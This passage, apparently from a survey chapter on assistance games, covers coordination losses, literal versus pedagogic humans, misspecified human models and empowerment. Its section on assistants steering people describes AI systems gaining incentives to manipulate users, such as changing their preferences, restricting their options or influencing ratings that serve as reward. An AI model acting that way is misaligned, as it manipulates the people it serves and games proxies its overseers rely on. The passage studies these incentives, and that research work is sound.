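AssistanceZero weakens the practical objection, because its goal head represents uncertainty about more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses well enough to help real people. However, a house can be divided into positions with ten possible blocks each, and there is no similar way to divide up everything a person might want from a chatbot. M R and colleagues avoided the problem by training directly on the results of conversations, so their assistant has no explicit probability distribution over goals.

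AssistanceZero works just as well when its policy head chooses actions without the search. The goal predictions then play no direct part in the choice, so good behavior in the game still does not guarantee that the assistant acts on the uncertainty in those predictions. With the search on, its actions would depend on the predictions, but the predictions could still be wrong for buildings unlike the houses it trained on.

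The tests with people show that what these assistants learned from simulated users can carry over to real ones. They do not show whether it carries over to new kinds of goals, which is the subject of Shah's argument. The houses and photographs in the tests were new to the assistants but came from the same collections as those used in training.

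## What is lost when the human does not coordinate

AssistanceZero and the chat assistants trained with simulated users learned to help people who do not adapt to them. An assistant and a human who planned together might do better. For a human who follows a policy h, the loss from not coordinating is the gap between the joint optimum and the best the assistant can do with that human:

loss(h) = J(π_H^opt, π_A^opt) − J(h, BR(h))

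The loss can't be negative, because the joint optimum is the best pair of policies, and h with BR(h) is one of the possible pairs. It is zero only if that pair is also a joint optimum. In the lamp example, where the human never touched the lamp, the loss was half a door.

The assistant can't recover this loss alone, since BR(h) is already its best policy for that human. The human has to behave differently, and often the assistant does too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair as the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns the goal. The loss is therefore the value of coordinating in advance, which most users never do with their assistant.

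### An expert is not always the best teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in some games, acting as if alone is not the human's best response to an assistant that learns by watching. In their example, the human and the assistant make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The human first makes two items, and the assistant sees them and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each.

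An expert who ignores the assistant makes two of whichever item is worth more, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. The assistant's best response is to make 90 of the item it saw the expert make, or 50 of each if the expert made one of each.

Now suppose θ is 0.49. If the human makes two staples, the pair has 92 staples, worth 46.9. If the human makes one of each, the pair has 51 of each, worth 51. The human gives up 0.02 on their own two items but gains 4.1 on the assistant's. The human's best policy is to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55), and this policy is part of the joint optimum.

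However, the average loss is small, since the literal pair earns 69.0 on average and the optimal pair earns about 69.3. The paper does not give these averages, but they follow from its rewards. Only 11% of the possible values of θ fall in the range where the expert's choice misleads the assistant. The theorem shows that a loss can exist, but its size depends on the task.

The loss looks larger in the second example, a simulated navigation task on a grid. The reward is highest around certain landmarks, and the assistant doesn't know which landmarks are good or bad. For the first half of the episode, the human steers while the assistant watches. The assistant then starts from a random position and moves by itself. An expert human goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the assistant learns where that spot is but little else. This is a problem if the assistant starts closer to another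 good spot.

The researchers compared this expert with an instructive human, who gives up some reward to show the assistant more of the map. Such a human visits both good areas, for instance. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the assistant's average regret over 500 random reward functions:

| Number of landmarks | Expert | Instructive human |
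|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 16.1 | 4.3 |

The figures measure only what the assistant missed after the demonstration, so they exclude what the instructive human gave up during it. They also come from simulated humans who knew exactly how the assistant would interpret their movements.

The results also depended on how rational the assistant assumed the human to be. The instructive human taught best when the assistant expected some mistakes. If the assistant expected near-perfect behavior, it predicted the same path for many reward functions, so the human could not show it which one was right.

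### The inference ceiling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac measured this kind of ambiguity. A literal human acts only to achieve the goal, and a literal assistant interprets every action as coming from such a human. Suppose an action is optimal for the true goal, which has k optimal actions in all, and that these actions are also optimal for a second goal, which has m. As β grows, a literal human comes to choose evenly among the optimal actions, so the action has probability 1/k under the true goal and 1/m under the other. If the assistant's belief in the true goal was b, Bayes' rule raises it to at most

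m b / (m b + k (1 − b))

The probability the assistant assigns to the human's true goal has a ceiling below 1, however rational the human is, because the human has no reason to avoid actions that would also suit someone with a different goal. If two goals have the same optimal actions, watching the human doesn't change the assistant's belief about which one the human has.

In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example, a human and an assistant build one of two shapes from four blocks. They have already stacked two blocks, and each of them will place one more, with the human going first. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks beside the tower. The tall shape needs one beside it and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block loses 1:

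| Human's block | Assistant's block | Reward if the goal is wide | Reward if the goal is tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside | Beside | 2 | 0 |
| Beside | On top | 0 | 2 |
| On top | Beside | 0 | 2 |
| On top | On top | −2 | 0 |

A literal human who wants the wide shape always places a block beside the tower. One who wants the tall shape is equally likely to start with either block. Here k is 1 and m is 2, so after the assistant sees a block beside the tower, its belief in the wide shape rises from b to 2b/(1 + b).

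If b is below 1/3, the new belief is still below one half, and the assistant puts its block on top. A human who wants the wide shape can't get it. If they place their block beside the tower, the assistant completes the tall shape. If they place it on top, the assistant puts its own beside the tower, which also completes the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the literal assistant "incorrigible" here because nothing the human does can change the result.

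The ceiling applies to a single observation. Each ambiguous action of this kind doubles the odds of the wide shape, so watching ten of them would multiply the odds by about a thousand. The ceiling is therefore most harmful when the assistant has to commit early.

### Four pairs of human and assistant

A pedagogic human also chooses actions to inform the assistant about the goal. In the block game, such a human places a block beside the tower if the goal is the wide shape and on top if it is the tall one. A pragmatic assistant expects this. If the human places a block beside the tower, the assistant concludes that the goal is wide and adds another beside it. If the human places a block on top, the assistant concludes that the goal is tall and still places its own block beside the tower.

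Suppose b is 0.2, so that one human in five wants the wide shape. The paper gives the rewards for each combination of blocks but not the average for each pair of players, which works out as follows:

| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.6 | 2.0 |

- **Literal human, literal assistant.** A block beside the tower raises the belief in the wide shape from 0.2 to 1/3, so the assistant puts its block on top. The pair always builds the tall shape, which earns 0 when the goal is wide and 2 when it is tall. The average is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.
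- **Pedagogic human, pragmatic assistant.** The pair always builds the right shape and earns 2.
- **Pedagogic human, literal assistant.** The human signals clearly, but the assistant still answers a block beside the tower with one on top. The average is again 1.6.
- **Literal human, pragmatic assistant.** When the goal is wide, the pair earns 2. When it is tall, the human starts beside the tower half the time, and the assistant takes this as a signal for the wide shape. The pair then earns 0, so the average for the tall shape is 1. Overall, the pair earns 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

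The loss from not coordinating is 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4. Neither player can reduce it alone, because the pair does no better if only the human changes and does worse if only the assistant changes. The literal pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, as is the pair in which both players ignore the lamp.

The loss depends on b, the prior probability that the goal is the wide shape. When b is below 1/3, the literal pair always builds the tall shape and misses a reward of 2 whenever the goal is wide, so the loss is 2b. When b is above 1/3, the assistant responds to a block beside the tower by placing another beside it. The pair then always succeeds when the goal is wide but fails half the time when it is tall, so the loss is 1 − b.

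| Prior belief in the wide shape | Literal pair earns | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.20 |

The loss peaks at 2/3, a third of the possible reward, when the assistant is undecided after seeing a block beside the tower. Above 1/3, the human can remove the loss on their own by always starting the tall shape with a block on top, because the literal assistant already gives the right replies. Both need to coordinate only when the assistant starts out fairly sure of the wrong goal.

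### One round of best responses

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reach the coordinated pair by starting with a literal human and working upward:

- H0 is a literal human who acts as if alone.
- R1 is an assistant that takes the human for H0.
- H2 is a human who considers how R1 will reply to each action.
- R3 is an assistant that takes the human for H2.

In the block game with b = 0.2, this procedure would fail if R1 always made its best reply. The pair would build the tall shape whichever block the human placed, so H2 would have no reason to prefer one block over the other under either goal. H2's choice would reveal nothing about which shape the human wants.

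Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this by making R1 slightly random. R1 chooses its replies with Boltzmann probabilities, using a rationality parameter of its own. With this parameter at 1, R1 follows a block beside the tower with another beside it 34% of the time, and follows a block on top with another on top 12% of the time. H2 then expects these rewards:

| Human's block | Goal is wide | Goal is tall |
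|---|---|---|
| Beside | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Each goal now has a single best action. A human who wants the tall shape prefers to start on top, because R1 is less likely to spoil the shape from there. R3 accounts for this preference, so it interprets a block beside the tower as a request for the wide shape. The two players arrive at the same code without discussing it, because both start from the same model of how a literal human behaves.

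The preference can be very weak. If R1's parameter is 10, a human who wants the tall shape expects only 0.0025 more from starting on top. A perfectly rational human would still act on this difference, but a human with β = 5 would choose almost at random. When b is below 1/3, β has to grow exponentially with R1's parameter for the human's choice to remain a clear signal.

The paper proves that one round reaches a joint optimum in games it calls action-separable. In these games, no action that is best for H2 under one goal is best under another. Also, if the assistant understands the signal, the pair can still get as much reward as if the assistant had known the goal from the start. No pair can get more than that, so a pair that gets this much is optimal. Checking the conditions and finding the policies takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side.

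The first condition requires at least as many human actions as goals. With ten recipes and four actions in the kitchen, a single action can't identify the recipe. The paper leaves open how to extend the method to games where an action narrows down the goals without identifying one.

One round also fails in the lamp example. A literal human has no reason to prefer the lamp on or off under either goal, so R1 learns nothing from the lamp and responds the same way whether it is on or off. H2 then has no preference either, so R3 ignores the lamp. Further rounds wouldn't help, because the two codes are equally good and nothing in the task distinguishes them, whereas in the block game the literal human's habits favor one code.

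The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the office-supply game, the human sometimes gives up a little reward to signal, yet one round of exact best responses still reaches the optimal pair.

### Noisy humans who respond to the assistant

A human can also coordinate imperfectly. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) models a Boltzmann-rational human whose Q-values account for how each action will change the assistant's belief. That change depends on how likely the human is to take each action under each goal, so the solution is a fixed point where the human's action probabilities and the assistant's interpretation are consistent with each other.

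They applied this to a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes. The pair succeeds only if it cooks the right one.

| Human's rationality | Success, literal pair | Success, coordinated pair |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 23.5% | 29.2% |
| β = 2.5 | 37.8% | 70.3% |
| β = 5 | 45.6% | 97.3% |
| Perfect | 70.8% | 100.0% |

The table helps distinguish losses caused by a lack of coordination from losses caused by noise in the human's actions. The joint optimum always succeeds. With β = 5, the literal pair succeeds 54 percentage points less often, but the gap is only 3 points if an equally noisy human takes the assistant into account, so nearly all of the loss came from the lack of coordination. With β = 1, the literal pair loses 76 points and coordination recovers only 6 of them, because a human who acts almost at random can't send a clear signal even when trying to.

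These figures are calculations for a small game in which the assistant has the correct model of the human. The human also has to know the assistant's current belief, or work it out from its actions.

Sometimes the outcome depends only on how the assistant interprets the human's behavior. In a simpler example from the same paper, the human wants soup but the assistant expects salad. The human waits for a turn instead of adding spinach. A literal assistant fails to infer the recipe from this, while a pragmatic one sees the same behavior and reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach.

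As with the lamp, more than one code can work. Fisac and colleagues describe a human who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. They suggest that assistants will need to take into account that people often settle on the most obvious code, which here is to match the colors.

Malik and colleagues solved larger games of this kind by recalculating the human's Q-values for every plan the assistant considers. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard exact method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while theirs finished in 0.16 seconds.

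The solution for the sandwich and the soup shows how a human can give up a turn to send a signal. After the assistant has prepared meat, a literal human who wants a sandwich makes meat or bread, while one who wants soup makes any of the three ingredients. If the two meals are equally likely at first, seeing bread raises the assistant's belief in a sandwich only from 0.5 to 0.6, which is the inference ceiling for k = 2 and m = 3. A coordinated human makes tomatoes for soup and does nothing for a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but the assistant can infer that the human wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have made tomatoes.

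In games with three ingredients, the coordinated pair always made the right meal, while the literal pair failed up to half the time. Malik and colleagues then varied how rational the human was and how rational the assistant expected the human to be. With four recipes, coordinated humans got the right meal more than 90% of the time on average, even when they made mistakes. Literal humans got it about 70% of the time if they were rational and about 40% if they were not. All these humans were simulated, although a very preliminary pilot study with 12 people gave the researchers some encouragement that people do teach this way.

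### Humans who do badly alone can be easy to help

People can be informative without trying to teach. In the assistive multi-armed bandit of Chan and colleagues, for example, the human is still learning which option is best. In each round, the human suggests one of several options (called arms, after the levers of slot machines). The assistant sees the suggestion but can choose a different arm. Only the human then sees whether the chosen arm produced a reward.

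Suppose the human follows win-stay-lose-shift, suggesting the last arm again if it paid off and another at random if it didn't. This strategy is poor for someone working alone, because the human abandons even the best arm whenever it fails. With two arms that pay off 90% and 50% of the time, the human spends a sixth of all rounds on the worse one, however long the game lasts.

The assistant can infer from each suggestion exactly whether the last arm paid off. It therefore has the same information as a single player who sees every payoff, and can use the best known strategy for that situation. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can match the optimal regret of such a player. No pair can do better, so the pair loses nothing even though the human never considers the assistant.

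They tested this with four arms and 50 rounds, training a neural network to assist each of several simulated humans. With help, the win-stay-lose-shift human had an average regret of 3.5, about half its regret without help. The best strategy for a human working alone had a regret of 3.2. Assistance improved the total reward by 3.75 for the win-stay-lose-shift human, but only by 0.60 for one who chose each arm with the probability that it was the best. That human's choices are more random, so they reveal less about the payoffs.

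Across the strategies tested, regret with assistance was lower when the human's first five suggestions revealed more about the best arm (correlation −0.82). The paper also derives a lower bound on how much information the human's actions must provide. For example, the assistant needs at least 8 bits from those actions to choose the best of 1,024 arms at least 90% of the time.

The win-stay-lose-shift human is so easy to help partly because the human's suggestions don't affect the reward until the assistant acts on them. When Chan and colleagues had the human and the assistant take turns choosing arms, the human's choices affected the reward directly, and win-stay-lose-shift became less attractive. As in the block game, signaling works best when it doesn't reduce the reward.

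A designer can't use how well people perform alone to estimate what is lost when they don't coordinate with the assistant. An expert whose actions suit many goals may be harder to help than a clumsy person whose actions are easy to interpret.

### When both sides learn to coordinate

A human and an assistant who work together repeatedly could learn to coordinate from experience. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a one-round game that the pair plays T times. The goal can change each time, but the players' actions do not affect the sequence of goals. In each round, the human sees the goal and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both see the reward.

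The paper measures success by assistance regret, which compares the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight:

α × (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward earned)

The paper's algorithms use α = 1 − 1/e (about 63%), the most that an efficient algorithm can guarantee unless RP = NP.

The algorithms don't have to search through every pair of policies. An assistant policy works like a menu that lists one reply for each human action, and the human picks the item that best suits the current goal. Adding an item never makes the menu worse, but each new item helps less as the menu grows. If the best item for some goal earns 0.8, a new item that earns 0.9 adds only 0.1. Mathematicians call these diminishing returns submodularity, and efficient methods for problems of this type achieve at least 63% of the best possible value.

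The two players then have to find matching policies without a central planner. The human runs the planning algorithm on the goals so far to produce policies for both players, then follows the human policy. The assistant never sees the goals. For each human action, it runs a separate learning algorithm to find which reply has recently earned the most reward.

The human and the assistant can learn to coordinate this way if the human rarely changes plans, because the assistant has to relearn its replies after every change. The human's algorithm therefore limits the number of changes to roughly the square root of T. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the pair's regret is at most the regret of the planning algorithm, plus what the assistant loses while adapting, plus a small term for the chance that the human changes plans more often than expected.

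Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total regret over T rounds grows as T^(3/4), so halving the bound on average regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the human announce a new plan through a sequence of actions, the total grows only as T^(1/2), and halving the average takes four times as many rounds. It is an open question whether players without such a code can learn as quickly.

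The guarantee is modest compared with what a literal pair can achieve. If the rewards in the block game ran from 0 to 1 instead of from −2 to 2, the joint optimum would earn 1 and the literal pair would earn 0.9 with b = 0.2, but the guarantee would be only 0.63. The guarantee is a minimum for every game, and the algorithms may do much better in practice, but it doesn't imply that learning to coordinate beats a best response to a fixed human.

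The algorithms also require the assistant to see the reward after each round, which an assistance POMDP doesn't allow. The human has to do most of the planning, including working out what the assistant should do, and then wait while the assistant learns it by trial and error. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long tasks with a single hidden goal, such as building a house, for future work.

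## What happens when the model of the human is wrong

An assistant that plays a best response to a model of a human is only guaranteed to help a person who matches that model. The model can fail to match a real person in three ways: it can assign the wrong probabilities to their actions, omit their goal from the list of possible goals, or become outdated as they react to the assistant.

### Wrong action probabilities

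In the earlier example, the modeled human moves left with probability 0.8 if the goal is A and 0.3 if it is B. Suppose a real person who wants B moves left 60% of the time, perhaps because there is less clutter on that side. The assistant still updates its belief using 0.8 and 0.3. After 60 left moves and 40 right moves, it puts the odds at about 6,000 to 1 in favor of A, so it helps with A.

More evidence makes this mistake worse. Under Bayes' rule, the assistant eventually favors the goal whose predicted behavior is closest to what the person does, even if none of the predictions is accurate. In this example, the assistant settles on the wrong goal if the person who wants B moves left more than 56% of the time. If they move left less often than that, it settles on B, although more slowly than its model implies. The size of an error in the model therefore matters less than whether it leads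 the assistant to mistake one goal for another.

Wrong probabilities can also ruin a plan when there is no hidden goal. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduces a simple version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it on a plate for a reward of 20. Both know the task, so the agent only has to predict its partner.

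The researchers trained some agents with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents. For another agent, they cloned a human model from recordings of people playing together, made it part of the environment, and trained the agent with PPO. An assistance POMDP uses the same construction.

The researchers first tested the agents with a second human model, cloned from recordings they had set aside. The agents trained with other agents had excelled with partners like themselves, but they struggled to match an agent that imitated people. The agent trained with a human model did much better. They then recruited 60 people, who each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with a human model earned significantly more reward overall. It did better than the alternatives in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

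The self-trained agents failed by waiting for things that people didn't do. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and stood beside it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they expected everyone to go around in one direction and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

A human model can also do harm if the assistant relies on it too much. Carroll and colleagues removed all randomness from their human models to keep planning manageable, so a planner given one of these models could predict that partner's next action exactly. The planner did well with that partner, but when paired with the second human model, it got stuck in loops and could do much worse than a planner that assumed an optimal partner.

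### Is the person teaching or just acting?

An assistant can also be wrong about whether a person is trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human*, asked which mistake is worse, taking a teacher literally or reading a lesson into the actions of someone who isn't teaching. Write H_L and H_P for the literal and pedagogic human, and A_L and A_P for the literal and pragmatic assistant. They prove that in any game with a shared reward

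J(H_P, A_P) ≥ J(H_P, A_L) ≥ J(H_L, A_L) ≥ J(H_L, A_P)

Each inequality follows from a definition:

- A_P is the best response to H_P, so replacing it with A_L can't help.
- H_P does at least as well with A_L as H_L does, because that is what the pedagogic human is trying to achieve.
- A_L is the best response to H_L, so replacing it with A_P can't help.

Taking a teacher literally is therefore never worse than treating a literal human as a teacher. In the block game, with a 20% chance that the human wants the wide shape, the four values were 2.0, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.2.

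The theorem doesn't imply that every assistant should be literal. In that game, a pragmatic assistant scores 0.4 more than a literal one with a pedagogic human and 0.4 less with a literal human, so it is the better choice if more than half of people are pedagogic. If the chance of the wide shape is only 10%, the pragmatic assistant is better only if more than 78% of people are pedagogic. If that chance is above one third, the two assistants give the same replies.

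Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people each crossed a grid with tiles of three colors. Each color could be safe or dangerous, so there were eight possible reward functions. In one condition, meant to capture ordinary behavior, participants earned points only for their own moves. In the other, participants knew that a learner would watch them, and they also earned the learner's points. These participants often visited several safe colors or walked in loops over safe tiles to show the learner which colors were safe.

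The assistant had to guess the reward function from a participant's moves. As the theorem predicts, the literal assistant did significantly better with people who were teaching than the pragmatic assistant did with people who were not. More surprisingly, the literal assistant also did slightly better than the pragmatic one when both worked with people who were teaching, although this difference was not significant. With simulated teachers, the pragmatic assistant did better than the literal one.

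One reason is that the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the people in the teaching condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. But at 90% the pragmatic assistant would still have beaten the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

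Giving the pragmatic assistant a model that predicted people better did not improve its guesses. Milli and Dragan explain that predicting actions and inferring goals are different tasks, and illustrate this with nine observations:

| | Action x | Action y | Action z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A model that matches these frequencies gives y a probability of one third under both goals. If the assistant considers the goals equally likely, seeing y does not change that belief. A second model wrongly gives y a probability of two thirds under goal 2. This model predicts actions less well, but an assistant using it gives goal 2 a probability of two thirds after seeing y, which matches the data.

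This example depends on a wrong prior, since goal 2 accounts for six of the nine observations, and the second model's error happens to cancel that mistake. With a correct prior, no model could beat the true probabilities on average. The warning still applies to imperfect models, because a model can get better at predicting habits unrelated to the goal while getting worse at predicting the differences that reveal the goal.

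### Accuracy or control

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied in 2026 that people's control over the outcome matters as well as robustness to a wrong model. They argue that a pragmatic assistant, whether or not its model is accurate, responds more to what people do and so leaves them more control. In the block game, the human's first block determines the shape if the assistant is pragmatic, but may make no difference if the assistant is literal.

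Both arguments are correct about the block game. A literal person can do worse with the pragmatic assistant at first, but can learn to start the tall shape with a block on top. When the literal assistant starts by assigning a fairly high probability to the wrong shape, nothing the person learns can change the result. The literal assistant is therefore safer for someone who will use it once, but the pragmatic one has an advantage if people can work out how it interprets their actions.

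Lazarski and Fernández Fisac didn't test their assistant with people. An experiment could settle the matter by having the same people use both assistants repeatedly, with some goals to which the assistant initially assigns low probability. It would need to measure how many people discover the signal, how quickly, and how much reward they lose before they do.

### Training with many human models

A designer who doesn't know which model of the human is right can train the assistant with several. In the lamp example, suppose half of people use "on" for food and half use it for wood. An assistant trained only with the "on for food" model averages −1.5 across both groups. One trained with both models ignores the lamp, guesses the first door and averages −0.5. But it also earns −0.5 with people who use "on" for food, while the assistant trained only with their model earns 0. Training with several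 models therefore lowers the reward with people whom the single model describes correctly, at least until the assistant can tell which kind of person it is working with.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested the agent CoMeDi, which learned from partners with deliberately different ways of coordinating. In an Overcooked study with 25 people, CoMeDi was the only one of four agents to beat an expert human partner's average score in the ring-shaped kitchen.

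Training an agent with varied partners helps only if the variety includes what real people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had trained with many partners who were all efficient at making onion soup. When a person preferred to make tomato soup, the agent added onions to the pot and produced worthless mixtures. The paper argues that the training partners must also have different preferences, including ones that lower the score.

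### When the true goal is missing

An assistant's probabilities over the goals on its list always sum to 1. If the human's true goal isn't on the list, the assistant puts all of its probability on wrong goals, often on the one that best fits the human's behavior.

For example, suppose an assistant knows of food far to the east and wood far to the north. It assumes that a person moves toward their goal with probability 0.7, and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. The person actually wants a tool in the southeast, and takes two steps east and four south. Under the assistant's model, these steps are 49 times as likely if the person wants food as if they want wood. If the assistant initially considered the two goals equally likely, it is now 98% sure that the person wants food. Yet a person moving at random would be about five times as likely to take these steps as the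 modeled person who wants food.

The assistant can notice this if it also considers that every option on its list may be wrong. Suppose it gives equal prior probability to food, wood and "none of these", with random movement under the last option. After the six steps, it assigns 83% probability to "none of these" and can wait or ask.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) applied this idea to a robot arm that learns from people pushing it. In one case, a person pushes the arm because it is too close to her, but the robot's possible objectives don't include distance from people. An ordinary learner would treat the push as evidence about something else. The paper's method estimates how relevant a push is to the robot's possible objectives, and learns less from pushes that none of them explains. In a study with people and a real arm, this reduced unintended learning.

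The method can't always tell a goal missing from its list from ordinary mistakes. If the person looking for the tool had taken three steps east and three south, the method would again have favored food, with a probability of 58%. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) calls this perhaps the method's biggest limitation. A longer list of goals makes the problem worse, because some goal on the list will usually fit the person's behavior. Lower confidence also means less help for people who pursue an ordinary goal in an unusual way.

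*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes another response, in which a robot explains which part of the task it doesn't understand and asks for a demonstration of that part. In the study, the robot lacked information about a person or a laptop near the path of a mug. The method requires a robot that can locate the gap in its own objective and a person with time to teach it.

Letting people take over also limits the damage from a wrong model of the human. In a user study of *Assistron* (2026), people used speech and a joystick to have a robot rearrange objects. The robot didn't know the arrangement they wanted, so it had to keep inferring what they intended, and they could step in at any time. Participants spent half as much time actively steering as they did with a joystick alone. This shows that the robot reduced users' effort, but not how often it would recover when a person's goal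 was one it couldn't represent.

### People who adapt to the assistant

A model fitted to people working alone can be accurate at first and become wrong as they adapt to the assistant. For example, someone who learns that the assistant opens doors may stop opening them and wait. If the assistant is waiting for the person's actions to reveal their goal, neither of them moves.

People in the Overcooked study adapted to the agents within minutes. Some learned the self-trained agent's preferred route and kept out of its way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why the human-model agent's lead was smaller with people than in simulation. The human-model agent's model of people was fixed, so it couldn't learn to take advantage of partners who adapted.

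One remedy, from Javdani's thesis, is to alternate between updating the model and updating the plan. He starts with a model of how a person acts without help. After each trial, he fits a new model to all the data so far, including data from earlier versions of the assistant. The new model stays as close as possible to the original while matching, for example, how often the person opposed the assistance. The assistant then simulates the person's reactions a few steps ahead and avoids help the person would probably oppose.

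He tested this online with 55 people, who steered a simulated robot through a grid. At any one time they could move it either horizontally or vertically, and switching between the two took much longer than moving. The assistant could help only by switching for them. The penalty in the table is proportional to the delays they experienced.

| Method | Average penalty per trial | How often the person and assistant undid each other's switch |
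|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 35.7 | |
| Model of people working alone | 18.8 | 5.7% |
| Model refitted after each trial | 18.1 | 3.3% |

Almost all the reduction in the penalty came from having an assistant at all. Refitting the model of the human reduced the penalty by only another 4%, but it prevented about two fifths of the conflicts. The penalty and the number of conflicts both fell over time even without refitting, because people learned to work with the assistant. Participants felt less in control with the refitted model than with no assistance.

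The refitted model also needs the right inputs. Javdani's model used only the last few steps, so it couldn't represent a person who was gradually learning. A designer can instead include whatever is changing in the hidden state.

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, did this with trust. Their robot takes objects from shelves while a person supervises. For each object, it can try by itself or ask the person to do it. The team's reward is 3 if the robot succeeds, -4 if it fails, 0 if the person interrupts its attempt, and 1 if it asks.

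Supervisors with high trust let the robot attempt difficult objects an estimated 94% of the time, compared with 43% for those with low trust, based on the behavior of 33 people. Under the resulting policy, the robot asks for help with a difficult object unless the probability that the supervisor has high trust is above about 0.73. With 18 new participants, this robot's median score was 84, compared with 69 for a robot that ignored trust and never asked for help.

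The researchers describe asking for help as a way to build trust when trust is low. Their evidence is weak, since they estimate a 13% chance that a request turns low trust into high trust, with an uncertainty of 17 percentage points. The policy also doesn't need this effect. The robot succeeds with 75% of difficult objects, so an uninterrupted attempt is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25. With possible interruptions included, an attempt is worth about 1.18 when trust is high and 0.54 when it is low, while asking is worth 1. A robot that maximized reward for the current object alone would therefore switch between asking and trying at almost the same probability of high trust, 0.73. The higher score may come mostly from estimating trust rather than changing it.

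### When the assistant steers the person

Participants reported more trust after working with the trust-aware robot than after the other one. A planner treats a change in a person like any other transition. If the model predicts that an action will make people more trusting, less careful or easier to predict, and that this will lead to more reward, an optimal plan may include that action even if no one programmed the assistant to influence people.

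*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) defines a system as having an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. One of the paper's examples is a program that recommends posts and can get more reward by changing what users like.

If the goal θ is fixed, the assistant has no incentive to change what the person wants. Suppose a person wants a sandwich, which takes four more steps to make, while soup takes two. Each step carries a penalty of 1. The assistant can spend one step praising soup, which changes the person's mind 80% of the time. If the assistant is rewarded for making whichever meal the person wants at the end, the total penalty is 4 without persuasion and averages 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.4 with it, so the assistant recommends the soup. If θ is the sandwich the person wanted at the start, making soup counts as a failure and the assistant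 gains nothing by persuading them.

The assistant can't change the person's goal, θ, but it still has an incentive to influence everything else about the person. It might put the tomatoes out of reach so that the person can't add one to the sandwich by mistake. This raises the reward, and the person's annoyance doesn't lower it unless the designer included annoyance in the reward. If the designer replaces θ with a measure that the assistant can influence, such as the user's ratings, the assistant has an incentive to influence that too.

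Assuming a fixed goal creates a different problem when people really do change their minds. Suppose the person in the left/right example pursues A for ten moves, eight of them to the left, and then switches to B. By the switch, the assistant is 99.5% sure of A. If three of the next ten moves are to the left, its belief in A falls only to 38%, so it has spent most of that time helping with a goal the person had given up. Modeling the goal as changeable would let the assistant respond faster, but the designer would then have to decide whether a change that the assistant caused should count.

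*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* mentions restricting the system to actions that don't affect people, or heavily penalizing influence, as possible remedies. Both could also rule out useful help, such as that of the vocabulary tutor described earlier, which is meant to change what the student remembers.

### Helping without inferring a goal

Empowerment methods do not infer the person's goals. A person's empowerment is the maximum mutual information between their next few actions and the state that results, so it measures how much their choices could affect what happens. If every action has a predictable effect, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states they can reach. A person who can reach 8 cells has 3 bits of empowerment. Opening a door to 8 more cells raises this to 4 bits, and opening a second door to the same cells adds nothing.

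*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared this approach with goal inference in a small grid. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in the center, and only the assistant could move the blocks. Goal inference always succeeded when its list of two possible goals included the true one, but it succeeded 55% of the time when the true goal was missing. With every cell listed as a possible goal, it still succeeded only 50% of the time.

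In the failures, the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person stopped beside it and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither acted again. An assistant that maximized empowerment would have moved the block, because this would have given the person somewhere else to go. This assistant succeeded every time, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 for goal inference with the correct short list.

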